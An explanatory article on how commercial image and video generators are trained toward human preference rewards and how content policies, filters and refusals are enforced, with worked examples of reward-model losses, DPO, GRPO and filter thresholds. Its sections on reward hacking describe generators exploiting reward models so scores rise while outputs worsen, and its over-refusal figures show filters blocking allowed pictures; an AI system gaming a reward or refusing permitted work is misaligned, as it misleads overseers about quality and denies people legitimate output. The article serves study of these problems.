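# Preference rewards and content policy in commercial image and video generators

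## What are preference rewards and content policies, and where do they act?

An image generator is a machine-learning model that turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. A video generator turns a prompt into a short clip. Many of these models can also edit an uploaded picture. OpenAI builds an image generator into its chat assistant, ChatGPT, and Alibaba develops the Qwen-Image family. Google sells several generators through its cloud service, including the Imagen and Gemini image models and Veo for video. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

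Companies train these models to make pictures that people like. They show people pairs of outputs, record which one each person prefers, and fit a score to those choices. That score is a preference reward, and further training adjusts the generator so that its outputs score higher. The same companies also have content policies, which are written rules on what their generators may show. Google Cloud, for instance, bars customers of its image models from making sexually explicit pictures, hate speech and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means intimate pictures, real or generated, of people who did not agree to them. Other rules protect a person's likeness (the recognisable face, body or voice of a real person) or cover realistic scenes of news events that never happened. Companies enforce the rules by surrounding the generator with refusals, filters on prompts and uploads, and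 filters on finished outputs, together known as the safety stack.

The two aims can conflict. A sexual deepfake of a film star can be sharp, well lit and exactly what the customer asked for, and still violate the content policy.

### One request, from prompt to picture

Suppose a customer asks a chat product for "a photo of a famous actor on a beach" and gives the actor's name. A language model reads the request before the image generator does, and it can decline the request or pass it on in different words. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model, its tests and its safeguards. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how ChatGPT rewrote requests, adding detail to vague ones to make the image more compelling and removing the names of public figures. Preference and policy therefore acted in the same rewriting step, which might add a sunset to the beach and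 remove the actor's name.

The next step is a filter, or classifier, which is a model that estimates how likely a text or picture is to break a rule. Google Cloud has separate error codes for a "celebrity" found in the prompt and one found in the output image, so the request for the actor can fail at either point. Some of its other categories apply to only one of the two. The filter for vulgar language checks prompts, and the filter for faces that the customer's settings disallow checks outputs. If the customer uploads a holiday photo of the actor and asks for an edit, the photo needs a check too. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the company analyses the upload and the instruction together, which makes sense because a harmless photo and a harmless-looking sentence can together produce a malicious edit.

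If the request isn't blocked, the generator makes a picture, and its training determines how the skin, the light and the swimwear look. Another model then inspects the picture before the customer sees it. If that model blocks the picture, the customer gets nothing. The system can instead answer a forbidden request with an allowed image, which is called a safe transformation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode trained to do this. A picture that passes carries provenance data, meaning metadata or an invisible watermark that records its AI origin.

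Each company sets its own product rules on whether users can generate a picture of the actor at all, and those rules change over time. With DALL·E 3, OpenAI tried to block all images of public figures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a new policy that allows images of adult public figures, subject to the company's other rules, and lets those who object opt out. Google's Veo rejects photorealistic depictions of prominent people unless the customer's project is on an allowlist, according to Google Cloud.

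### How noise becomes an image

Most image and video generators are diffusion models or close relatives. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains the basic idea, which is to corrupt real pictures during training so that the model learns to undo the corruption. The developer adds a known amount of random noise to a captioned photograph and trains a neural network to predict that noise from the noisy picture, the caption and the noise level. The network's error is the squared difference between its prediction and the true noise. After many millions of training examples, the developer can generate a picture by starting from pure noise. At each step, the network uses the prompt to predict the noise and the sampler removes some of it, until a clean picture remains. Many systems save computation by running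 these steps on a compressed version of the picture and decoding it into pixels at the end.

A flow-matching model predicts a direction instead of noise. In its simplest form, training draws a straight line between a noise sample and a real picture, picks a point on the line, and teaches the network the direction from that point to the picture. To generate a picture, the model starts from noise and follows its predicted directions in small steps. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes flow matching with a transformer as the dominant design in video systems of 2024 and 2025.

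OpenAI's 4o image generation is instead autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each element of its output from the ones before it, as a language model does with words. It is built into the chat model and can draw on what that model has learned. OpenAI says this design improves instruction following and makes it possible to transform uploaded pictures, and it lists both abilities as sources of new risk.

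None of these designs contains a rule about actors or nudity. The network produces what its training made likely.

### The training stages

The first stage, pretraining, uses a huge collection of captioned pictures. Developers apply content policy at this stage mainly by filtering the collection, but filtering has drawbacks. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters on sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for the worst categories. The looser filters enlarged the dataset and reduced a bias against generating women, whose pictures the old filters had removed disproportionately. An early version of the model still sometimes drew suggestive images from innocent prompts, such as one describing a person enjoying a picnic in a park. OpenAI found the problem especially pronounced in images of women.

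In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a much smaller set of examples, typically chosen for visual appeal and for how well the caption fits. The model learns to imitate these examples without receiving scores on its own outputs. The developer can also apply content policy when choosing the examples.

In preference tuning, the last stage, the generator usually makes pictures for a batch of prompts, a reward model rates them, and an update makes highly rated pictures more likely. The update usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A diffusion model takes many steps to make a picture, so the developer needs a way to credit each step. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) treated each denoising step as a decision, gave a reward only for the finished picture,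 and weighted every step in the update by that reward. One of their rewards was an aesthetic score learned from 176,000 human ratings. Another was the size of the compressed image file, which the method could raise or lower. The procedure raises whatever score the developer supplies, and the developer decides whether that score takes content policy into account. Among the variants, GRPO compares scores within a group of outputs for one prompt, and DPO learns from pairs of better and worse outputs without a separate reward model.

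### The reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, written r(prompt, output). Its training data are human choices: for this prompt, this person preferred one picture and rejected the other. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, is that the probability of a choice depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(preferred beats rejected) = σ(r(prompt, preferred) − r(prompt, rejected))

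Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the pairwise loss:

loss = −log σ(r(prompt, preferred) − r(prompt, rejected))

This loss appears in *ImageReward* (2023), which presents an early reward model for images, and in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of Alibaba's generator.

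Suppose the reward model scores two beach pictures, giving 2.0 to the one people preferred and 1.0 to the other. The gap is 1, the predicted probability of the human choice is σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the model had reversed the scores, the gap would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31, so training would correct the scores much more strongly. If the preferred picture scored 3 points higher than the other, the loss would be only 0.05, and the model would have little left to learn from the pair.

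The number's meaning depends on what the annotators looked for. Qwen's annotators judged pictures in a strict order of priority: match to the text, structural distortion, texture, and then aesthetic appeal. "Preference" here therefore covers more than beauty. It doesn't cover compliance with a content policy, however, and an annotator who ranks matching the text first will favour the picture that most fully delivers what the prompt requested.

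Elo scores apply nearly the same mathematics to whole models. On a public leaderboard, visitors see two pictures from different generators and vote for one. If model A has rating R_A and model B has R_B, the expected share of votes for A is 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)). This share is 50% when the ratings are equal, 64% when A leads by 100 points, and 91% when it leads by 400. In the classic scheme, a model gains points for a win and loses them for a defeat, and an unexpected result changes the ratings more. An Elo score therefore summarises a model's average appeal against its rivals, while a preference reward rates a single picture for a single prompt.

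The public votes used to rank image generators can also serve as the target for training new ones. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million vote pairs from the Arena leaderboard, covering more than 100 image models.

### Degrees and limits

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding ten to every score doesn't change the loss, so the scale has no natural zero that separates acceptable pictures from unacceptable ones. When an annotator compares two forbidden pictures, one still wins, and the reward model is trained to score it higher than the other unless the company discards such pairs or gives its annotators different instructions.

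Preferences are a matter of degree, so a slightly better sunset can make up for a slightly worse hand. A policy rule usually sets a limit that gains in beauty should not override. For example, a nude picture of a real person who did not consent should be unacceptable however beautiful it is.

The difference matters when a company writes the policy into the reward. Suppose it subtracts 2 points for a violation. An allowed picture of the actor scores 1.0. A forbidden one scores 3.5 before the penalty and 1.5 after it, so training still favours the forbidden picture. A penalty of 5 would fix this pair, but any fixed penalty fails when the gap in appeal is larger than the penalty. A true limit excludes every picture that breaks the rule before the best of the rest is chosen. Lamba and colleagues sort the research partly by whether a method treats safety as an explicit constraint or as one more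 preference. Many methods do the latter, using a single reward that is high for an attractive, faithful image and low for an unsafe one.

Some content limits depend on context. OpenAI's 2025 rules for 4o image generation generally allowed violence in artistic or fictional settings but tried to prevent photorealistic gore in certain contexts. Deciding whether a picture breaks such rules takes judgement, but high visual quality does not excuse a violation.

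### Two kinds of error

To enforce a limit, a company has to detect violations. Detectors sometimes let a policy-breaking picture reach the user (an unsafe output) and sometimes block a request that the policy allows (a false refusal, which system cards call over-refusal).

The unsafe output rate is the share of test requests that end with an unsafe output. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in its standard mode, 3,112 prompts written to provoke violations led to 685 violating images, 27 of which got past every check. The unsafe output rate was therefore 0.9%, but the checks missed 3.9% of the violating images. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary customers see a violating image, because they rarely write such prompts.

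Making a filter stricter blocks more forbidden pictures, but it can also block allowed ones. For example, a filter might score finished pictures from 0 (surely fine) to 1 (surely forbidden) and block everything at or above a threshold. Four forbidden pictures score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35, while four allowed ones score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05. The allowed picture that scores 0.70 might be a swimwear advertisement.

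| Threshold | Forbidden pictures shown | Allowed pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Because the two groups overlap, no threshold gets all eight right. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, the company needs a filter that gives the advertisement a low score and the forbidden picture, now scored 0.35, a high one.

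Adding a second check can have much the same effect as lowering the threshold. When OpenAI tested 4o image generation on prompts from outside testers, filters alone gave an unsafe output rate of 4.5% and a false refusal rate of 5.9%. Adding refusals by the chat model lowered the unsafe output rate to 2.9% but raised the false refusal rate to 14.4%.

The right threshold depends on whether it is worse to block a harmless picture or allow a harmful one, which varies by subject. For uploaded photographs, OpenAI tuned a classifier to label doubtful cases as children. It caught 97% of the photorealistic children in a test set, but one in five of the pictures it labelled as children showed something else, such as a young-looking adult. That error rate is easy to defend for a rule against editing pictures of children, but an equally cautious threshold for violence in general would probably block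 many film posters.

Google lets customers make part of this choice. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists three thresholds for Imagen and warns that the loosest reduces blocked requests but may increase objectionable content. The setting does not seem to control every check. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer had chosen the loosest threshold and allowed pictures of adults, then asked for a close-up of "John Smith" with short brown hair and a sharp suit. Imagen returned only an error code, which Google's documentation assigns to prompts that mention celebrities.

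## How do companies train generators toward what people prefer?

Preference tuning changes what a generator tends to make, whereas a filter can only accept or reject the output. Some of the most detailed public accounts of preference tuning come from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, which has published reports on several versions of its commercial Seedream image generators and Seedance video generators.

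### Seedream 2.0, step by step

According to *Seedream 2.0* (2025), ByteDance started by collecting a million prompts from training captions and users' requests, and threw out the vague ones. It then gathered pictures from different models and from different versions of the same model. This variety matters because the reward model will later score pictures from a generator that has improved since the annotators did their work.

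Annotators compared the pictures on several dimensions, including how well they matched the prompt and rendered written words, and how attractive they were. ByteDance aimed for Pareto optimality, where no dimension can improve without another getting worse. It had already seen a trade-off in the preceding stage, supervised fine-tuning, when a small set of artistic pictures made the outputs more beautiful but weakened their match to the prompt. The team had to rebalance the training data to limit the damage.

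ByteDance used the annotations to train three reward models, one each for prompt match, aesthetics and text rendering. All three were versions of CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture fits a caption. ByteDance used CLIP's output directly as the reward. The text-rendering reward applied only to prompts that called for writing, such as a shop sign.

The team updated the generator by maximising the rewards directly. Because a reward model is a neural network, software can calculate how a small change in each of the generator's weights would change the picture, and how that would change the picture's score. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the score. The ImageReward paper introduced a similar method. ByteDance also looked at DPO and at the reinforcement-learning method of Black and colleagues, and judged direct maximisation an efficient and effective way to combine several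 rewards.

ByteDance needed more than one round of tuning. After the first, annotators judged pictures from the improved generator, and the team trained a new reward model that accounted for the remaining bad cases. It then tuned the generator again with the new reward model and repeated the cycle. ByteDance found this more stable than updating the reward model continuously during training.

ByteDance also used preference tuning on two models that work alongside the generator. One is the language model that rewrites users' prompts. For each prompt, the team produced several rewrites, generated pictures from them, picked a good and a bad picture based on aesthetics and prompt match, and trained the language model to favour the rewrite that led to the good one. ByteDance credits the rewriter as a whole with a 30% gain in aesthetic quality and a 5% gain in prompt match. The other model enlarges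 the finished picture, and the team used a fourth reward model to train it to produce richer texture.

### Larger reward models

For the next version, ByteDance replaced CLIP with a vision-language model, a language model that can also process images. The *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) says the team gives this model a written question and uses the probability that it answers "Yes" as the reward. ByteDance enlarged the reward model from 1 billion parameters to more than 20 billion and found that larger models judged images better.

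*RewardDance*, a paper from ByteDance (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), describes a reward model that compares two pictures made for the same prompt and judges whether the second is better. When the team trains the generator, one of the two is a reference picture. To choose references, the team generates up to 16 candidates, compares them using the reward model, and keeps the best. The generator earns a high reward when the reward model rates its new picture as probably better than a reference. With the two best of 16 candidates as references, the final model scored 83.6 for prompt match, compared with 80.6 with the two worst.

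People assign that score by checking whether the pictures show the key elements of 240 test prompts. The maximum is 100, and Seedream 3.0 scored 74.1 before preference tuning. The table gives its score after tuning with reward models of five sizes. It also shows how often each reward model agreed with recorded preferences on pairs similar to its training data and on pairs from outside datasets.

| Reward model size (parameters) | Accuracy on familiar pairs | Accuracy on outside pairs | Seedream's score after tuning |
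|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 84.8 |

The 4-billion-parameter model was less accurate than the 2-billion one on familiar pairs, yet it produced a much better generator. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on unfamiliar pairs predicts the outcome better. That makes sense, since tuning keeps producing pictures unlike those the annotators saw. The relation isn't exact, though. The 8-billion model gained two points over the 4-billion one with almost the same accuracy on unfamiliar pairs.

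The reward model receives its criteria in words, so a company could in principle include a content rule. The four criteria in the published example all concern how well the output matches the prompt in objects, text, style and surroundings.

*Seedream 4.0* (2025) adds joint training, in which one model learns to generate pictures and to edit uploaded ones in the same post-training stages. ByteDance reports that this worked better than training a separate model for each task. It describes the preference tuning only briefly and does not name any reward dimensions. Seedream 5.0 Lite came out in 2026. *BizGenEval* (2026), a benchmark for commercial graphics, cites a product page for that model and a technical paper for Seedream 4.0.

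### Video: three rewards and a rule for choosing pairs

In video, movement can also go wrong. *Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes three reward models. The foundational model scores prompt match and structural stability, such as whether a body keeps its shape. The motion model penalises visual glitches and favours larger, livelier movement. The aesthetic model scores only keyframes, still frames taken from the clip, because ByteDance holds that a video's beauty comes mainly from them. Training maximises the combined reward.

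The annotators followed a rule meant to keep the three dimensions separate. For each dimension they chose a best and a worst clip, and the best clip had to be at least as good as the worst one in the other two dimensions. Suppose they are judging clips of a dancer by motion. In clip A the dancer moves most gracefully but the colours are washed out, while in clip B the dancer is clumsy but the colours are rich. The rule excludes this pair because A has worse colours. If many such pairs entered the data, the motion reward model might learn to associate washed-out colours with good motion, and the generator would then be trained to produce them.

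The rule protects only the dimensions that annotators label. A clip that violates the content policy could still be the best clip for motion, unless policy compliance were one of those dimensions.

*Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), which describes a later model that generates sound and video together, lists audio fidelity as an added goal of the rewards, alongside motion and aesthetics. ByteDance asked evaluators to tell the next model's clips from real footage and, according to *Seedance 2.0* (2026), used the results in tuning the model's aesthetics. In April 2026 that model led the Arena text-to-video leaderboard by 79 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 61% of votes against the runner-up.

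Kuaishou, which sells the Kling video generator, has published more about its annotation. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), co-written by members of the Kling team, describes a dataset of 108,000 clips that 12 generators made from 16,000 prompts. Annotators compared 182,000 pairs of clips on visual quality, motion quality and prompt match, and could declare a tie on any of the three.

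The ties were useful because a reward model trained only on wins and losses often gave clearly different scores to clips that people considered equal. The researchers therefore used a version of the Bradley–Terry model that includes ties as a third outcome. With their setting, two clips with equal scores have a 67% chance of tying, and each has a 17% chance of winning.

The model computes the two quality scores before it processes the prompt, so a clip gets the same scores whatever the customer asked for. This makes the measurement cleaner, but the scores cannot reflect any rule that depends on the request.

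### Whether the rewards cover safety

None of the rewards that ByteDance names for Seedream 2.0, Seedance 1.0 or Seedance 1.5 pro concerns safety or content policy. The same is true of the criteria in the RewardDance paper and the three dimensions in the Kling team's study. The reports on Seedream 3.0 and 4.0 do not list what their rewards measure, so those rewards may or may not cover safety or content policy.

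Safety comes up at other stages. For Seedance 1.0, ByteDance used classifiers to remove pornography, explicit violence, child exploitation and explicit nudity from the training videos. For Seedance 2.0, the company refers in general terms to a structured safety assessment throughout development. Liu and colleagues removed unsafe prompts before generating any clips. This was a sensible way to protect hired annotators, but it left their reward model with little or no evidence of how people judge such requests.

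Researchers often define the goal more broadly. Li and colleagues list safety as an objective of alignment in video generation, along with following instructions, coherence over time, realistic motion and visual quality. ByteDance's published video rewards cover most of these objectives, but not safety.

### DPO: learning from a pair

Direct maximisation needs a differentiable reward model. DPO avoids this need because, according to Lamba and colleagues, such methods fold the reward-model step into the training objective.

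For an image generator, the method compares prediction errors. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, known as the reference model. It adds noise to the preferred picture, has both models predict that noise, and records the two errors. It then does the same with the rejected picture. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of preference tuning for filling in missing parts of pictures, gives the loss in this form:

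loss = −log σ(−β × [(E_preferred − E_preferred,ref) − (E_rejected − E_rejected,ref)])

E is the error of the model being trained, and "ref" marks the error of the reference model. The number β sets how strongly the method keeps the new model close to the reference model.

At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose both reference errors are 0.50 and, after some training, the model's error has fallen to 0.48 on the preferred picture and risen to 0.51 on the rejected one. The bracket is now −0.02 − 0.01 = −0.03, and with β at 50 the loss is −log σ(1.5), or 0.20. The model has become better at reconstructing the preferred picture and worse at reconstructing the rejected one, which makes it more likely to generate pictures like the preferred one.

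With β at 100, the same small change brings the loss down to 0.05, so further training does little to move the model away from the original. A large β therefore weakens preference learning.

The formula can give a low loss even when the model has become worse at both pictures. If the errors rose to 0.52 on the preferred picture and 0.60 on the rejected one, for example, the loss at β = 50 would be only 0.02. Something similar may explain why Liu and colleagues found that long training with their version of DPO badly damaged the quality of the clips while scores on particular dimensions improved. They limited the damage by training only a small set of added weights.

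### GRPO: learning from a group

GRPO uses fresh pictures instead of stored pairs, and turns each picture's score within its group into a group-normalised advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four pictures of a beach get rewards of 2, 3, 5 and 6, the mean reward is 4. The squared distances from the mean are 4, 1, 1 and 4, which average 2.5, so the standard deviation is √2.5, or about 1.58.

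| Picture | Reward | Distance from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | −1.26 |
| B | 3 | −1 | −0.63 |
| C | 5 | +1 | +0.63 |
| D | 6 | +2 | +1.26 |

Training then makes C and D more likely and A and B less likely, and the advantages determine how large each change is. To give training something to adjust, the method adds a little random noise at every generation step, so each picture follows its own slightly random path. The update makes the random steps that led to D more likely and those that led to A less likely.

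The advantages depend only on how rewards differ within the group. If the four rewards were 5.01, 5.02, 5.04 and 5.05, the advantages would not change, so a barely visible difference can affect training as much as a large one. If all four pictures broke the content policy, an equal penalty on each would cancel out, and training would still reinforce D.

GRPO also crudely gives the same credit to every step in generating a picture. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, estimate that close to half of the individual adjustments may lower the reward. They propose generating two similar pictures from the same starting noise and moving the model along the difference between them, toward the one with the higher reward. In their tests, this method reached a given reward 5 to 19 times faster than Flow-GRPO,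 a standard version of GRPO for flow-matching models.

The evidence on which method works best is mixed. ByteDance found direct maximisation more efficient and effective than DPO and GRPO for Seedance 1.0. McAllister and colleagues tested a variant of direct maximisation that traces the reward back through every generation step. After 200 rounds, it scored 67 on a test of prompt match, against 71 for Flow-GRPO and 82 for their own method. The two findings may not conflict, because ByteDance scores a direct prediction of the finished clip and so seems to avoid tracing the reward back through many of those steps. Each team also found its own method best, in tests on its own models.

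### How widespread preference tuning is

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, surveyed 14 well-known image generators released since mid-2023. They found no report of preference tuning for five, the latest of which was FLUX.1 Kontext (May 2025). Five other generators have public technical reports from August 2025 or later, and all five generators use preference tuning.

| Model | Company | Release | Methods |
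|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | Alibaba | August 2025 | DPO, Flow-GRPO |
| Seedream 4.0 | ByteDance | September 2025 | Not named |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Tencent | September 2025 | DPO, MixGRPO, SRPO |
| Z-Image Turbo | Alibaba | December 2025 | DPO, Flow-GRPO |
| LongCat-Image | Meituan | December 2025 | DPO, DanceGRPO, MPO |

The companies disclose too little to tell for the remaining four generators, which are Google's Imagen 4 and Gemini 3 Pro Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2.

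Duan and colleagues conclude that preference tuning has become standard. That is probably right, although the survey measures what companies report, and a company can tune a model without reporting it. The apparent starting date also depends on the sample, which omits Seedream 2.0, a model whose preference tuning ByteDance described in March 2025. All five models in the table come from Chinese companies, so the survey shows little about practice at Google or OpenAI.

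Qwen-Image, HunyuanImage 3.0 and Z-Image Turbo are all trained with both DPO and a form of GRPO, and Tencent also uses SRPO for HunyuanImage 3.0. A plausible reason for combining methods is that DPO takes less compute, since it can learn from pairs that annotators have already judged, while GRPO has to generate and score new pictures throughout training. It is unclear from the survey whether Alibaba or Tencent rewards safety in these models, because the names of the methods don't indicate what the rewards measure. Alibaba's annotation priorities for Qwen-Image-2.0, however, do not include content policy.

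### Reward hacking and the drift penalty

A reward model only approximates human judgement. The one that Liu and colleagues built agreed with annotators on 74% of the pairs that had a clear winner, where guessing would give 50%. That beat the earlier models they tested. But a generator trained hard to raise the score can exploit the reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking. The score then rises while the pictures stop improving or get worse.

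The usual defence is the drift penalty. With it, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution of outputs has moved from the original one. This objective has an exact solution, in which the new probability of each output is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β).

A small example shows how much β matters. Suppose the original model makes a plain picture 90% of the time, with a reward of 0, and a dramatic one 10% of the time, with a reward of 1. The dramatic picture's share rises to 23% with β = 1 and to 86% with β = 0.25.

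In the same formula, an output that the original model never makes still has zero probability, however high its reward. Real training only approximates the formula, but this may be why filtering the pretraining data can still matter after preference tuning. The penalty keeps the model close to its original behavior, good or bad, regardless of content policy.

Liu and colleagues compared two versions of their DPO method. One kept the penalty constant, and the other relaxed it at the noisiest generation steps, where it proved too weak. They trained both on the average of the three rewards. The table shows how often the reward model scored the tuned model's clips higher than the original model's.

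| Version | Visual quality | Motion quality | Prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty relaxed at noisy steps | 88% | 91% | 28% |
| Constant penalty | 91% | 81% | 68% |

An even contest would give 50%. The first version's clips looked and moved better but followed the prompt much less closely, although prompt match made up a third of the reward. On VBench, a separate benchmark, the first version scored below the original model, while the constant version scored slightly above it. Human evaluators also judged the constant version better than the original.

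Liu and colleagues warn that their reward model can keep giving high scores to clips that people consider clearly worse. They attribute this to the model being differentiable, which maximising the reward directly relies on.

McAllister and colleagues saw another symptom after long training with Flow-GRPO. Grid-like patterns came and went in the pictures, and the visual style changed in ways unrelated to the reward. The team had switched off the drift penalty to make the methods easier to compare, so their results probably overstate the problem in a commercial system. They explain that any property the reward does not measure can drift, and this applies beyond their experiments. A reward for legible text may not account for the rest of the picture and can even harm it, and a reward for prompt match does not specifically limit how much clothing people wear, for example.

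Viewer judgments and test scores can also reward shortcuts. ByteDance observed that several leading video models slow down the action, which makes clips look more stable but less lively, so it added liveliness to its evaluation.

Wu and colleagues argue that large reward models largely solve the problem. They treat a collapse in the variance of rewards late in training as a sign that the generator has probably settled on a few high-scoring kinds of picture. The variance shrank early with reward models of 1 or 2 billion parameters but stayed high with 26 billion. This is encouraging, and human scores for prompt match also rose. But varied rewards show only that the outputs still differ, and Wu and colleagues mainly test prompt match, leaving motion and aesthetics to future work.

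### What the weights change

A company that combines several rewards has to decide how much each one counts. Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of that decision by leaving the generator's weights unchanged and steering each clip with the reward models during generation. The percentages again show how often the reward model scored the steered clip higher than the original model's.

| Weights (visual : motion : prompt match) | Visual quality | Motion quality | Prompt match |
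|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 0 : 1 | 61% | 46% | 70% |
| 0.1 : 0.1 : 0.8 | 67% | 64% | 61% |
| 0.1 : 0.1 : 0.6 | 69% | 68% | 53% |
| 0.5 : 0.5 : 0 | 86% | 93% | 27% |

Motion became slightly worse than in the original model when all the weight was on prompt match. When prompt match had no weight, the clips looked and moved much better but matched the prompt less well in nearly three cases out of four. Giving just a tenth of the weight to visual quality and another tenth to motion quality raised the motion figure from 46% to 64% and lowered prompt match by 10 points.

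McAllister and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained an image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on three rewards. The first was PickScore, a public reward model that predicts which picture people will prefer. The second was a vision-language model's score for whether the picture matched its caption. The third added PickScore to one tenth of the caption score. They measured the results with separate tests.

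PickScore alone did little for prompt match, and the caption reward alone did little for human preference. With the team's own training method, combining the two rewards gave the best results on both tests, perhaps because each reward limited the drift that the other allowed.

With all three rewards, the tuned models produced less varied outputs than the original model when given the same prompt repeatedly, and variety fell fastest with PickScore. A customer might therefore get one style where the original model offered many.

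In a final experiment, the team replaced the reward model with one researcher's preferences. Over about four hours, the researcher picked one picture from each of 3,200 pairs while the model trained on the choices.

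## Does training for preference push images toward what policies forbid?

People rarely choose a picture for a single reason. Someone who picks the sharper of two portraits may also be picking the prettier face or the smaller swimsuit, and a reward model trained on many such choices can learn all of these tastes. Researchers have tested several public reward models for this problem, and the result most relevant to content policy concerns sexualised images of women. There is much less evidence about commercial generators.

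### Raising the score of one picture

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, studied how a picture of a person changes as software raises its reward score. They used ReNO, a method that adjusts the random noise from which a picture starts and keeps the generator's weights fixed. The generator makes a picture from the noise, a reward model scores it, and software calculates how to change the noise to raise the score. ReNO repeats this 100 times, and the team compared the last picture with the first.

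The test used three open generators that make a picture in a single step: SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a fast version of PixArt-α. Each prompt combined a gender, a racial or ethnic group and an everyday situation, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike".

The study compared six scoring models. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS (Human Preference Score) learned from human choices between pictures. CLIP and VQAScore measure how well a picture matches the prompt, and an aesthetic predictor rates the picture without using the prompt.

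The team measured sexualisation in two ways. A classifier sorted each picture into one of four levels of "not safe for work" (NSFW) content, and the team counted every level above the lowest, "neutral", as NSFW. Other software measured skin exposure, the share of the visible person that is bare body skin.

PickScore had the largest effect on both measures. Between the first and final pictures, it raised the NSFW rate by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. Skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The largest increase in the NSFW rate, 25 points, came from using PickScore with PixArt-α. Some of the final pictures showed nudity or sexualised poses that were not in the prompt.

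A picture rated above "neutral" does not necessarily break a content policy. Google Cloud, for instance, bans sexually explicit pictures, but this study could count a non-explicit picture of a woman in a bikini as NSFW. The 19-point rise therefore shows a move toward what policies forbid, but actual violations probably rose by less.

### How much of the effect comes from the reward

Any method that changes a picture 100 times might make it stranger or more revealing. To check this, Abdel Magid and colleagues included a control score, Incompression, which depends only on the amount of fine detail in a picture and uses no human training data. If nudity also rose with Incompression, the generator or the procedure would be part of the cause.

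The paper's main text describes this control as rewarding fine detail, but the formula in the appendix rewards the absence of fine detail. The paper also plots the control's results without giving the numbers, so the background effect is hard to subtract from the 19 points.

The reward models can be compared with each other because they all went through the same procedure. But ReNO multiplies each score by a preset weight, from 0.01 for CLIP to 5 for HPS, and these weights may not give the reward models equal influence on the image. PickScore might have the worst results partly because it had the most influence. The gap between women and men under PickScore is firmer evidence, because the weight was the same for both. Even that gap could partly reflect the generators, if producing a revealing picture of a woman takes a smaller change to the noise than producing one of a man.

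### Changes in race and gender

In a second experiment, the team searched for noise that would produce a person of a chosen race and gender from a prompt that mentioned neither, such as a Black female doctor from "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". ReNO then raised the reward using the same neutral prompt. The team labeled each picture before and after this step by comparing it with portraits of people who had reported their own race and gender.

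With HPS, 89% of the pictures that started with a non-White person ended with someone the software classified as White. The figure was 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. Pictures that started with a White person overwhelmingly ended with one too.

The team's reverse test weakens the explanation that almost any disturbance to the unusual starting noise found by the search could have returned the generator to its default image of a doctor. When ReNO lowered the reward instead of raising it, non-White subjects generally kept their classification. HPS and ImageReward also ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest when the team scored existing pictures that differed mainly in race or gender, even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest".

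A picture of a White doctor breaks no content policy, but the experiment is relevant because it shows that raising a reward can change the person depicted in ways the prompt did not mention. *From Preferences to Prejudice* examined a related problem in video. According to Abdel Magid and colleagues, it found gender and racial preferences in the datasets behind HPS and PickScore.

### Why attractive faces win

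In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) looked at the human choices themselves. They recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. Participants believed that AI had generated all the faces, but two in each set were real photographs. Afterwards, they rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

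The main analysis compared only the two real photographs, which removes most differences in image quality. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether the instruction asked about "image fidelity/quality" or "aesthetic preference". If attractiveness made no difference, results at least this strong would occur by chance with a probability of 0.0018 for the first instruction and 0.0006 for the second.

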